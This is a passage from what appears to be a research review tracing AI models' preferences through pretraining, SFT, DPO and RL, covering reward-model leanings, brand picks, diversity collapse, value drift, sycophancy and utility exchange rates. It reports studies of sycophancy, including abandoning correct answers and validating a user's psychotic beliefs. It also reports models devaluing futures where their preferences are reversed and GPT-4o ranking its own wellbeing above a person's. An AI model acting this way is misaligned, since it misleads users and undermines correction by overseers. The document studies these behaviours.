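The formula works even if neither model was trained from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would make Gemma answer like Llama. An answer has a high implicit reward if Llama gives it a much higher probability than Gemma does.

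The raw ratio is misleading for very improbable tokens, though. Suppose Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 40%. The log-ratio is log 8, or 2.1. If a meaningless code fragment has a probability of one in a trillion in Gemma and one in a billion in Llama, its log-ratio is log 1,000, or 6.9. The fragment would rank far above "Freedom", although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

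score(y) = ½(π₁(y) + π₂(y)) · (log π₂(y) − log π₁(y)).

With this weighting, "Freedom" scores 0.47 and the code fragment scores less than a hundred-millionth. The weighted score is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other, but it highlights the differences a user could notice.

To check the method, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" or "obedience", and compared the result with the original. With the conversation format used in fine-tuning, the weighted score ranked all ten words at the top, as did three of the seven alternatives. Without that format, one alternative, which weights by the second model's probability alone, performed just as well. The researchers chose the average because swapping the two models then reverses the ranking.

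In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, and "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. However, these comparisons used a single prompt and two groups of closely related models, so they are not independent confirmations.

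### Identical training on different models

The ten existing reward models differ in size, developer and training data as well as in the underlying model. To isolate the effect of the underlying model, Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. They used the Skywork dataset, which had about 77,000 pairs, and subsets of the Unified Feedback dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran an exhaustive token search on the saved versions.

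In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start of training. It narrowed over the first four saved versions and stabilised about a third of the way through, without closing. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

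The gap between the two models depended more on the number of preference pairs than on their source. Narrowing it took about 100,000 pairs or more. This figure is specific to the experiment, which measured the gap with one prompt on two small models trained with LoRA. It is unknown whether training all the parameters would have narrowed the gap with fewer pairs.

The researchers also trained reward models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based ones did. Training on 106,000 pairs did not close the gap to the other two, and during training on Skywork the gap seemed, if anything, to widen. The amount of data needed to remove an inherited difference therefore depends on which models are compared.

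Two reward models from another developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama, still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. This developer used a different method, which keeps the part of the language model that predicts tokens and adds a term to the training error to preserve the model's ability to generate text. That term could also preserve the base models' original leanings, but Christian, Thompson and colleagues did not train matching models without it, so the cause is uncertain.

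This much data may be necessary because reward models learn only from comparisons between paired answers. If few pairs contrast an answer about freedom with one about love, training does little to directly change how the model ranks the two, and the base model's leaning can persist. Two reward models can then rank most ordinary answers correctly and do equally well on a benchmark, but still give their highest scores to different answers about what the greatest thing is.

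### Honesty and kindness in tuned models

At about the same time, another group found similar persistence in models that write answers. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied how models balance honesty against kindness. In one scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker privately rates it between one and five stars. The model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases, such as "amazing" and "not amazing".

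They interpreted the choices with an existing model of polite human speech, in which the probability of a phrase u is proportional to

exp(α(w₁ · information(u) + w₂ · kindness(u) + w₃ · presentation(u))).

Information measures how well a listener could infer the true rating from the phrase. Kindness is the rating the listener would infer on average, so vague praise for a bad cake scores well. Presentation measures how clearly the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The researchers estimated the three weights and the projected balance, φ, from each model's choices. A φ of 1 means the speaker wants to appear entirely informative, and 0 entirely kind. α measures how consistently the model chooses the phrases with the highest weighted total.

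Murthy and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, using DPO or PPO, an RL algorithm, for a total of eight combinations of model, dataset and algorithm. The datasets were UltraFeedback, which has labels from an AI model and emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and HH-RLHF, which has human labels and emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness.

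The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on information, and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness. Each dataset shifted both models, but the models did not converge. Qwen still gave more weight to information than Llama did, and less to presentation.

The projected balance was an exception. With PPO, φ moved to about 0.7 in all four combinations, while with DPO it approached 1 for Qwen but not for Llama. This may be because all the PPO runs used ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, so the Qwen models also learned from a Llama-based score. The experiment did not test this explanation with a second reward model.

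In both this study and the reward-model experiments, differences shrank early and then persisted. However, Murthy and colleagues trained for only one pass through the preference data, and longer training might have brought the models closer. On the other hand, every run began with SFT on the chosen answers from its preference dataset, which may have reduced the original differences. Because the study started with instruction-tuned models, it cannot show whether the differences between Qwen and Llama came from pretraining or from their makers' own post-training.

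### From single words to full answers

Reward models rarely score one-word answers in practice, so Christian, Kirk and colleagues also searched for longer answers with high scores, using an algorithm that repeatedly replaces individual tokens. The results resembled those for single words, and one of the best answers to "What is the best thing ever?" praised authentic love. But many of the answers were ungrammatical strings with emojis that a tuned model is unlikely to write. The searches for two- and three-token answers used only a Gemma-based reward model, so they don't show that the difference from Llama persists in longer text.

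Evidence from ordinary answers suggests that reward models are sensitive to the styles of particular language models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) calculated how probable each of 4,800 full-length answers was under ten language models. For each answer, they took each model's average log-probability per byte and subtracted the median of the other nine models' averages. A high value means the answer is unusually typical of that model.

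In all five reward models tested, these values had weak but statistically significant correlations with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A correlation of 0.4 accounts for about 16% of the variation in the ranking of rewards. Some styles were associated with higher rewards and others with lower ones. This does not reproduce the finding about love and freedom, because the measure covers style in general and may also pick up differences in quality.

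The underlying model also isn't always the main influence. Fein and colleagues tested how often reward models preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions they otherwise answered correctly. Two Skywork reward models, built on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B using the same training procedure, did so 24% and 31% of the time. An Allen Institute for AI reward model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, did so 58% of the time. Changing the training made a larger difference here than changing the underlying model. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the result shows that the findings about agency and communion don't automatically extend to sycophancy.

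### Effects on the model being trained

An inherited bias matters more if the reward model and the model it trains share an origin, because the bias then enters the objective twice, through the reward and through the KL penalty. Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to produce "love" as "freedom", and a reward model built on the same language model scores "love" 0.1 higher. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the ideal tuned model would favour "love" by 3 × exp(1), or about 8 to 1. Replacing the KL penalty would remove only the starting model's part of this bias.

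Developers have a practical reason to use a reward model related to the model they are training. In experiments with PPO, *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that performance fell significantly when the reward model came from a different version of the language model than the one in training. It fell similarly when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A reward model from an unrelated family might counteract an inherited leaning, but it would also introduce leanings of its own.

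Developers also tend to build reward models on a few families of base models. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, reported that at least half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. When they trained 40 chat models into reward models on the same data, the best alternatives scored 3 to 14% higher than Llama 3 models of similar size. Higher accuracy is therefore a good reason to switch to another family, but it doesn't indicate whether the new reward model leans towards agency or communion.

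It is still unclear how much these leanings affect the answers users get. Christian, Thompson and colleagues argue that the differences in the highest-scoring words will affect models trained with these rewards. This is plausible because RL makes high-scoring answers more likely, but the study measured only the rewards. A direct test would be to train copies of one language model with reward models that differ only in their base model, then compare the copies' answers.

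The researchers also did not identify which pretraining texts made Gemma favour love and Llama favour freedom. The two families differ in their tokenizers, network designs and data, and no experiment varied just one of these. To trace the preference to particular texts, researchers would have to pretrain models that differ only in whether their data included those texts.

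## Open models followed from one training stage to the next

Pretraining several models that differ only in a few texts is expensive. Testing one model after each training stage is cheaper and can also narrow down where a preference came from. This requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters, from the end of each stage. Most developers release only the final checkpoint, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the intermediate checkpoints and the post-training data for its OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models.

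### From naming a brand to picking one

The brand study that found the switch from Nike to Brooks traces a single preference in the most detail. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product and service, from soda to cloud providers. In three versions of each question, the model had to name, choose or recommend a brand and reply with only the brand's name. Each of these versions ran eight times per model. In a fourth version, run four times, the model first recommended brands in its own words and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

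| Question | Answers that match the model's own usual brand when naming | Categories, out of 42, where the most common brand differs from the one named |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | – |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

Random variation doesn't explain these changes. When Parikh split the naming runs into two halves, the most common brand in every category was the same in both.

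The models mostly switched to the same new brand, from Chrome to Firefox, Delta to Singapore Airlines and WhatsApp to Signal. The brands they usually named are market leaders, while most of the ones they picked are smaller brands with a specialist following. A model's usual brand still appeared in 83% of its recommendation lists and came first in 60% of the lists that included it. But the model picked it from only 37% of those lists, compared with about 30% expected from a random draw.

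The AI assistant category needs a separate explanation. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other developers' models. This favouritism didn't extend to other products. Google's models recommended Google search and Chrome less often than other models did.

### The stage at which the pick moves

Parikh then followed OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tülu 3 8B from the base model through SFT, DPO and RL. He gave the base models unfinished sentences instead of requests. The base model of Tülu 3 continued "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 samples, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The recommended brand differs from the named one in 16 categories. Wording the sentence as advice raised the recommended brand's share in 7 to 10 of these, depending on the base model, and lowered it in at most one. The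 link between these brands and advice therefore exists before post-training, as expected from the calculation about copying frequencies in different contexts.

Parikh compared all the stages on the same choice by showing each checkpoint a list with the named brand, the picked brand and a third brand. The table gives the probability of choosing the picked brand over the named one, averaged over both orders and the 26 categories where the two brands differ.

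| Pipeline | Base | After SFT | Change at DPO | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points | 16 to 33 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points | 6 to 16 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points | 7 to 25 |

SFT changed the figure by at most 6 points, and RL changed it little after DPO. When the lists came from each model's own recommendations after SFT, the change at DPO was smaller but still clear, at 14, 9 and 14 points. For Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, from another developer, the figure rose from 58% to 79% between the base and final versions, but there are no public checkpoints in between.

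The result depends somewhat on the measure. When OLMo 3.1 32B recommended a brand directly instead of picking from a list, it had already moved a long way towards the picked brands at SFT, and it moved further at DPO. On lists from OLMo 3 7B's own recommendations, the probability of the picked brand rose from 37% to 51% at DPO, the largest DPO change in the table. Its share of the model's written answers rose only from 34% to 36% at that stage, then reached 42% after RL. In the other two pipelines, both measures rose at DPO.

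All three pipelines come from one developer, so they can't show how other developers' models acquired the same switch. The questions were also short and left out budget, running style and other personal details, so the models might make different recommendations in a longer conversation.

### Preference data with almost no brands

The preference data contain almost no comparisons between brands such as Brooks and Nike. Parikh searched 260,000 OLMo 3 preference pairs for requests that mention one of the 26 categories along with a word such as "recommend" or "best". The first brand in the chosen answer was the picked brand 3 times and the named brand 5 times. For rejected answers, the counts were 1 and 5. These are far too few examples to teach 26 preferences directly. The SFT data favoured the named brand, which came first in 43 answers, while the picked brand came first in 8. However, the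 search would miss indirect associations, such as a general tendency for chosen answers to praise privacy or craftsmanship.

DPO also changed choices unrelated to brands. When asked to choose a sauce, OLMo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% as a base model, 27% after SFT and 67% after DPO, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. This example is extreme, and a good part of the shift came from SFT. Parikh measured how much asking models to "choose" rather than "name" something raised the odds of the answer they usually choose. Across 23 everyday categories, DPO increased this effect by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.5 on average, depending on the pipeline.

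Parikh checked whether DPO had just promoted each model's second choice, since DPO can make already likely answers even more likely. The base model's second choice was the picked brand in only 2 or 3 of the 26 categories.

Parikh suspects the preferences come from the models that judged which answers were better. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models, and the top-rated answer became the chosen answer. He took the categories where GPT-4o recommends a different brand from the Tülu base model's favourite, and had each checkpoint choose between the two. DPO moved the choice 8 points towards GPT-4o's brand, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14 points.

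This is weak evidence that a judge passes on its own favourites. Parikh had to use the current GPT-4o, not the August 2024 version that rated the data. GPT-4o probably also shares many of its recommendations with other models, so the 8 points may just reflect the general shift. Testing only brands that GPT-4o recommends and most other models don't would separate the two explanations. The OLMo 3 data have no single judge, but Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer in half of the pairs. At DPO, one OLMo pipeline moved 4 points away from the brands Qwen recommends and the other moved 3 points towards them, but neither change is distinguishable from zero. Models can pick up a trait from preference data that contain no explicit reference to it, as happened with OLMo 3's sycophancy, but the brand study did not test whether the brand preferences arose that way.

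### Naming settles at SFT

An earlier survey by the same researcher points to SFT instead. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of all answers to "Name a tree", and "serendipity" 46% of those to "Pick a word". He scored each model by its surprisal, the average of −log₂ of the share of other models' answers that matched its own. An answer that half of the others gave scores about 1 bit, and one that an eighth of them gave scores about 3. The scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4. In three open pipelines, SFT moved models the most towards the answers that other models give, and later stages changed little.

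Both results can be true because the studies used different questions. In the census, models were asked what comes to mind, and SFT teaches a model to answer such a question with one obvious word. In the brand study, they were asked which option is better, the same judgment recorded in preference data. Since both studies used checkpoints from the same model families, the difference in stage probably comes from the kind of choice rather than from the models.

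For only 14 of the 96 categories, the models' most common answer was also the one that appears most often in general text. For example, "potato" is a more frequent word than "carrot" but made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models had chosen among their answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answer would have averaged 12% of responses, but it averaged 63%. So models weren't simply copying how often words appear in general text. They could still be copying how often words appear in narrower contexts, such as lists of typical vegetables, which the general frequencies don't measure.

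### Where answers lose their variety

Researchers disagree about whether models lose variety in their answers at SFT or at DPO. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from two sizes of OLMo 3 and two of Tülu 3. They turned each answer into a vector representing its meaning and measured the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. After SFT, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most questions, and DPO and RL raised it only slightly.

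This comparison started after SFT, so it can't show how much variety SFT removed. To examine SFT, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. The model then preferred a particular image for four of the five topics. When they added one metaphor per topic to the training data, the added image appeared in 48 to 92% of the answers if it was the model's favourite, but in only 1 to 12% if it was the sixth most common. The model did not pick up any of the food metaphors, such as time as a sandwich.

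Prompting alone could produce similar behaviour in a base model. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers. Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT reveals and amplifies existing tendencies but doesn't introduce new ones. The claim that it introduces no new ones is too strong, because five to seven copies were enough for a model to learn an implausible metaphor about time. The base model, the researchers' tuned version and Meta's tuned version also sometimes favoured different images, so pretraining leaves several images that a tuned model could come to favour.

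*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) shows that the stage at which diversity collapses depends on the training data. The researchers compared versions of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code and stories. The Think version reasons before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. Both went through SFT, DPO and RL, but with different data. The table gives the change in the variety of meanings at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

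| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Think's SFT data came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, so it restored some of the variety that Think's SFT had removed. DPO then removed most of it again. DPO had little effect on Think because SFT had left little variety to lose. Versions that went straight from the base model to RL kept 93% of the variety, so post-training does not inevitably cause these losses.

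The choice of tasks probably explains part of the remaining disagreement. Karouzos and colleagues found that DPO reduced Instruct's variety most in summaries and reasoning about code, while Fortier and colleagues tested open-ended questions. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers, and only a loss of variety among equally good answers is evidence of a preference. When the researchers compared correct answers alone, 38% of the decline remained on one programming test and 83% on a test of following instructions.

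### Stances and values

Studies of opinions and values also disagree about which training stage produces them. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) post-trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models themselves and saved frequent checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the model answered 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

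Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) quickly set the model's stance, which depended on the dataset. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 1 point and that of a supporting answer by 15.

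Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two popular preference datasets and reported little or no further change, but their figures vary by training method. On climate change, support rose by 1 point with DPO, 20 with PPO and 27 with SimPO, a method related to DPO that does not use the starting model as a reference.

They attribute the generally small changes to pairs in which both answers take much the same stance. To test this, they made a dataset from 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answers were chosen, DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO left it unchanged, probably because its KL penalty kept the model close to the SFT model. DPO can therefore change a stance when the pairs contain a clear contrast, though the brand study suggests that a visible contrast is not always necessary.

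*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* reports clear changes in OLMo 3 7B's values during both SFT and DPO. The test used about 44,000 requests, each putting two of 265 values in conflict, such as playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. A judge model rated how far each answer favoured each value, and a Bradley-Terry model turned the ratings into a ranking of the values. Safety-related values rose during SFT, whose data included explicit safety examples, and fell during DPO. RL changed the ranking little.

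The 265 values do not change independently, because for many of them the answer that best expresses the value is a refusal, as when a model protects intellectual property by declining a request. A change in how often the model refuses can therefore shift dozens of values at once. The researchers wrote a second set of requests and model answers without refusals, which weakened this link but did not remove it. So OLMo 3 may have changed mainly in its willingness to comply.

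These studies examined different traits and used different training data, so comparing them can't show which matters more. A model could keep its stance on immigration during DPO while becoming more willing to help with risky requests. The chosen and rejected responses in OLMo 3's preference data may also have differed more in compliance than those in the popular datasets did in political stance.

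### Conflicting results on sycophancy

Sycophancy allows a better comparison, because two groups studied the same checkpoints. Blank and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 3 7B much more likely to abandon correct answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy. They tested OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, another open model, on three benchmarks. SycEval challenges a model's correct answers to math and medical questions. The Perez benchmark measures agreement with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT measures how much a model flatters or validates people who ask for personal advice.

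The table gives the change in each score in percentage points. The preference stage is DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3.

| Test | Stage | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval (facts) | Base to SFT | −12.5 | −17.9 | −8.1 |
| | Preference stage | −5.4 | +3.3 | −5.8 |
| Perez (opinions) | Base to SFT | +20.4 | +8.0 | +12.7 |
| | Preference stage | 0.0 | +2.2 | +7.2 |
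| ELEPHANT (advice) | Base to SFT | +35.4 | +31.0 | +27.0 |
| | Preference stage | −2.4 | +4.0 | −0.8 |

After SFT, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after the preference stage. That figure overstates how much of the final tendency was present by then, because a model that ignored the user's opinion would still agree with it about half the time on the Perez benchmark. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, so its SFT score was 92% of its final score, but only 83% when both are measured from 50%. The base models scored highest on SycEval, but they may have changed their answers because they were inconsistent rather than to please the user.

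The effect of a training stage depends on the pipeline. On SycEval, sycophancy rose at DPO in OLMo 3 and fell in Tülu 3, and Blank and colleagues found the same rise and fall with their own test. The effect also depends on the trait measured. DPO made Tülu 3 less likely to give up a correct answer but more likely to agree with an opinion. In OLMo 3, agreement with opinions rose more during RL, by 11.7 points, than during SFT or DPO.

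Much of the remaining difference between results comes from the measure used. On factual questions, OLMo 3's rate of giving way rose at DPO from 12% to 32% in Blank and colleagues' test, but only from 60.5% to 63.8% in SycEval. SycEval's higher starting point doesn't fully account for the smaller rise, because the odds of giving way grew by a factor of 3.5 in the first test and 1.15 in SycEval.

The two studies challenged models differently. Blank and colleagues asked for very short answers and mostly claimed only that the answer was wrong. In SycEval, another model wrote increasingly elaborate objections, up to arguments with citations. All of Blank and colleagues' models gave in more often when the challenge named a specific wrong answer. DPO may therefore have weakened OLMo 3's resistance to bare contradiction while barely changing its response to detailed arguments. Using both kinds of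 challenge on answers to the same questions would test this.

### From the stage to the cause

The stage at which a preference appears doesn't show what caused it, because each stage combines a dataset, a training method, a step size and a starting model. Further experiments can separate these factors. Blank and colleagues trained OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint to imitate only the chosen answers from the preference data, and sycophancy rose by less than half as much as with DPO. Six other methods that contrast good and bad answers raised it at least as much as DPO did. The contrast therefore mattered more than the details of DPO.

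Yang and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations that is associated with sycophancy, and measured how strongly the training texts activated it. SFT and preference data scored about the same on average in two of the three models, but SFT used 7 to 43 times as many examples. They infer that models are exposed to more sycophancy during SFT, although they acknowledge that the measurement doesn't prove a cause. Counting examples overlooks the contrast within each preference pair, which weakens this argument against blaming preference data. They also found that the chosen answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones in all three models.

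A preference that appears at SFT may also have begun in the preference data of a different model, because much SFT data consists of answers from models that had already gone through preference training. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that WildChat made models neutral because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which often avoided taking sides.

Some methods try to trace a change in a model's behaviour to individual training examples by scoring how much each contributed. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* applies one to OLMo 3, which began to validate a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. The highest-scoring preference pair favoured compliance, while the lowest-scoring pair favoured refusal. But some example will score highest for any behaviour, and the ranking does not explain why the examples that favoured refusal failed to prevent the change.

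The same project therefore tried to predict, before training, how a model's values would change, using the average difference between its activations for chosen and rejected answers. The predictions were generally better than chance, and using 1% of the data gave similar results to using all of it. The predictions failed for a dataset meant to make models harmless. Its chosen answers were safer than its rejected ones, yet OLMo 3 became less safe after training on the pairs. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than those the model would have written itself, so the effect of a pair depended on the model as well as on the two answers.

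## Tests of finished models: how consistent their choices are

Anyone with access to a finished model can question it, even without checkpoints from earlier in training. Researchers first have to show that its answers reflect a preference rather than the wording or order of the options.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, reports the largest early test of this kind, covering 23 chat models, 18 open and 5 proprietary. Each prompt asked the model to choose between two outcomes from a set of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. For most experiments, the researchers ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1, with the two outcomes in both orders.

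Testing all 124,750 possible pairs would have been expensive, so an algorithm chose which ones to ask about. It began with random pairs, fitted utilities to the answers, and then concentrated on outcomes that had similar utilities and few comparisons so far. In the fitted Thurstonian model, each outcome's bell curve has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

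where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Mazeika and colleagues call a model's preferences coherent if it decides firmly between most pairs, rarely chooses in circles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), and makes choices that the fitted utilities predict. All three improved with scale, which the researchers mostly measured by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. Coin flips would produce 25%, because two of the eight ways to settle three pairs form a circle.

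This consistency is strong evidence that the choices aren't random, but weaker evidence for what the researchers describe as the model's own value system. Many of the outcomes are easy to rank, and a model that had only learned which events people consider good would also put poverty reduction above an asteroid impact every time.

The researchers also tested whether the models' utilities behave like those of a rational agent. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. Larger models were also more likely to name their highest-utility option when answering freely, for example when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, and the largest models did so more than 60% of the time. Larger models also gave lower utilities to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed. These are answers to hypothetical questions,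 and the researchers say the results don't show that current models resist being changed.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known result concerns exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a curve to the utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b.

Setting two countries' curves equal shows how many lives in one country have the same utility as one life in the other. GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. In another test, it valued one atheist's life about as much as the lives of ten Christians. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

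A large exchange rate can come from a weak preference, though, if the model's utilities rise slowly with the number of lives. In an invented example, a = 0.2 for both countries, every σ is 1, and one Japanese life has a utility 0.46 higher than one American life. By the formula above, the model would choose the Japanese life only 63% of the time. But it would take ten American lives to match the utility of one Japanese life, because 0.2 × ln 10 is about 0.46. The curves fitted GPT-4o's utilities closely, but a rate of "ten for one" still combines how much a model favours one group with how little its utilities change with the number of lives.

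Magnitudes also call for caution because a model's numerical judgments can conflict with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a described person would pay for various items. The difference between two prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers departed from this rule, and no single utility function could reproduce them. The judgments were about other people's preferences, so they don't refute the exchange rates.

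### Retraining towards a simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly with Llama 3.3 70B, which played six citizens for each question. The citizens' ages, occupations and other details came from US census data, and their party affiliations were assigned at random. If four of the six chose the first outcome, the target probability for that outcome was two thirds.

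They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give these probabilities on 10,196 questions. A second term in the training error kept the model's internal activations on ordinary requests close to their original values. On 2,550 other questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. In free answers, it named its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. The researchers also report visibly less political bias.

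The test questions were new pairs drawn from the same 373 outcomes. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model could learn each outcome's rank and use it to answer the new pairs. The 90.6% is therefore weak evidence of how the model would treat unfamiliar outcomes. The targets also reflect a language model's estimate of what Americans think.

### Adding a neutral answer

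The exchange rates came from prompts that didn't let the model rate two lives as equal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) paired each of the 11 countries in the original analysis with every other and asked GPT-4o which country's person it would rather save. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when it answered on a four-point scale with no middle option, but on a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in 100% of comparisons.

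Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell conclude that the model's answers are largely constructed in response to the question format. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, noting that a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly but still reveal a ranking across many forced choices. The two groups agree on much of what GPT-4o does, but disagree about whether a ranking that appears only when the model has to choose is a bias or a way of breaking ties.

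Models can break ties very consistently. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told seven recent models to choose at random among options designed to be equivalent, such as symbols, directions or colours. They ran each of 200 prompts 50 times with reasoning switched off. In some cases, a model chose one of four options 97% of the time. They measured randomness as the entropy of the choices divided by the highest possible entropy, which gives 1 for even choices and about 0.12 for a 97/1/1/1 split. On English text prompts, this index ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5.

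Zheng and colleagues report that the effect persists across languages, although its size can change greatly. Kimi's index fell to 0.18 in Chinese. Models may also have real preferences among some of the options, such as brands. But how often a model picks an option in a forced choice doesn't measure how much it would sacrifice for that option, because a model that picks the same one nearly every time may be giving up very little.

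A better test of the exchange rates would keep the neutral answer but use unequal numbers, such as one Japanese life against five American lives. The model should save the one if its exchange rate is really ten to one, but the five if it favors Japanese lives only to break ties. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell compared only one life with one life.

### Changes in format and wording

In the same paper, researchers tested how much survey answers depend on how the questions are presented. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 180 questions from international opinion surveys. The researchers reversed the direction of the answer scale, or asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is one standard deviation of the differences between countries in human answers.

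In another experiment, the models compared cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The results changed significantly for three of the six cultural dimensions when the models were asked for a short explanation before the rating, for three when their assigned role changed among hiring manager, job applicant and career coach, and for five when the number of points on the scale changed.

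Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities were much more stable in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The utilities correlated strongly when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, reworded the questions or replaced A and B with other labels. They also changed little when the questions followed a long software engineering task.

These findings are compatible. The 500 outcomes differ greatly in value, so a correlation across all of them stays high even if neighbours in the ranking change places. The cover letters were supposed to have the same content, so small changes in format could change the choice. Mazeika and colleagues also made the model choose between two options in all these checks, so their results don't show what happens when it can answer neutrally.

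In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) compared how consistently models and people answer questions about values. They used GPT-4 to help write over 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They then checked whether a model's answers stayed similar when they reworded or translated a question, asked a related one on the same topic, or asked for an open-ended reply. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the 165 human participants, or more so.

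Consistency varied by topic. On a measure of inconsistency that runs from 0 to about 0.46, the chat version of Llama 3 70B scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. The base model scored about 0.1 on women's rights and 0.2 on euthanasia. Averaged over topics, the chat model scored 0.19, the base model 0.12 and people 0.29. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is immoral and still want it to be legal.

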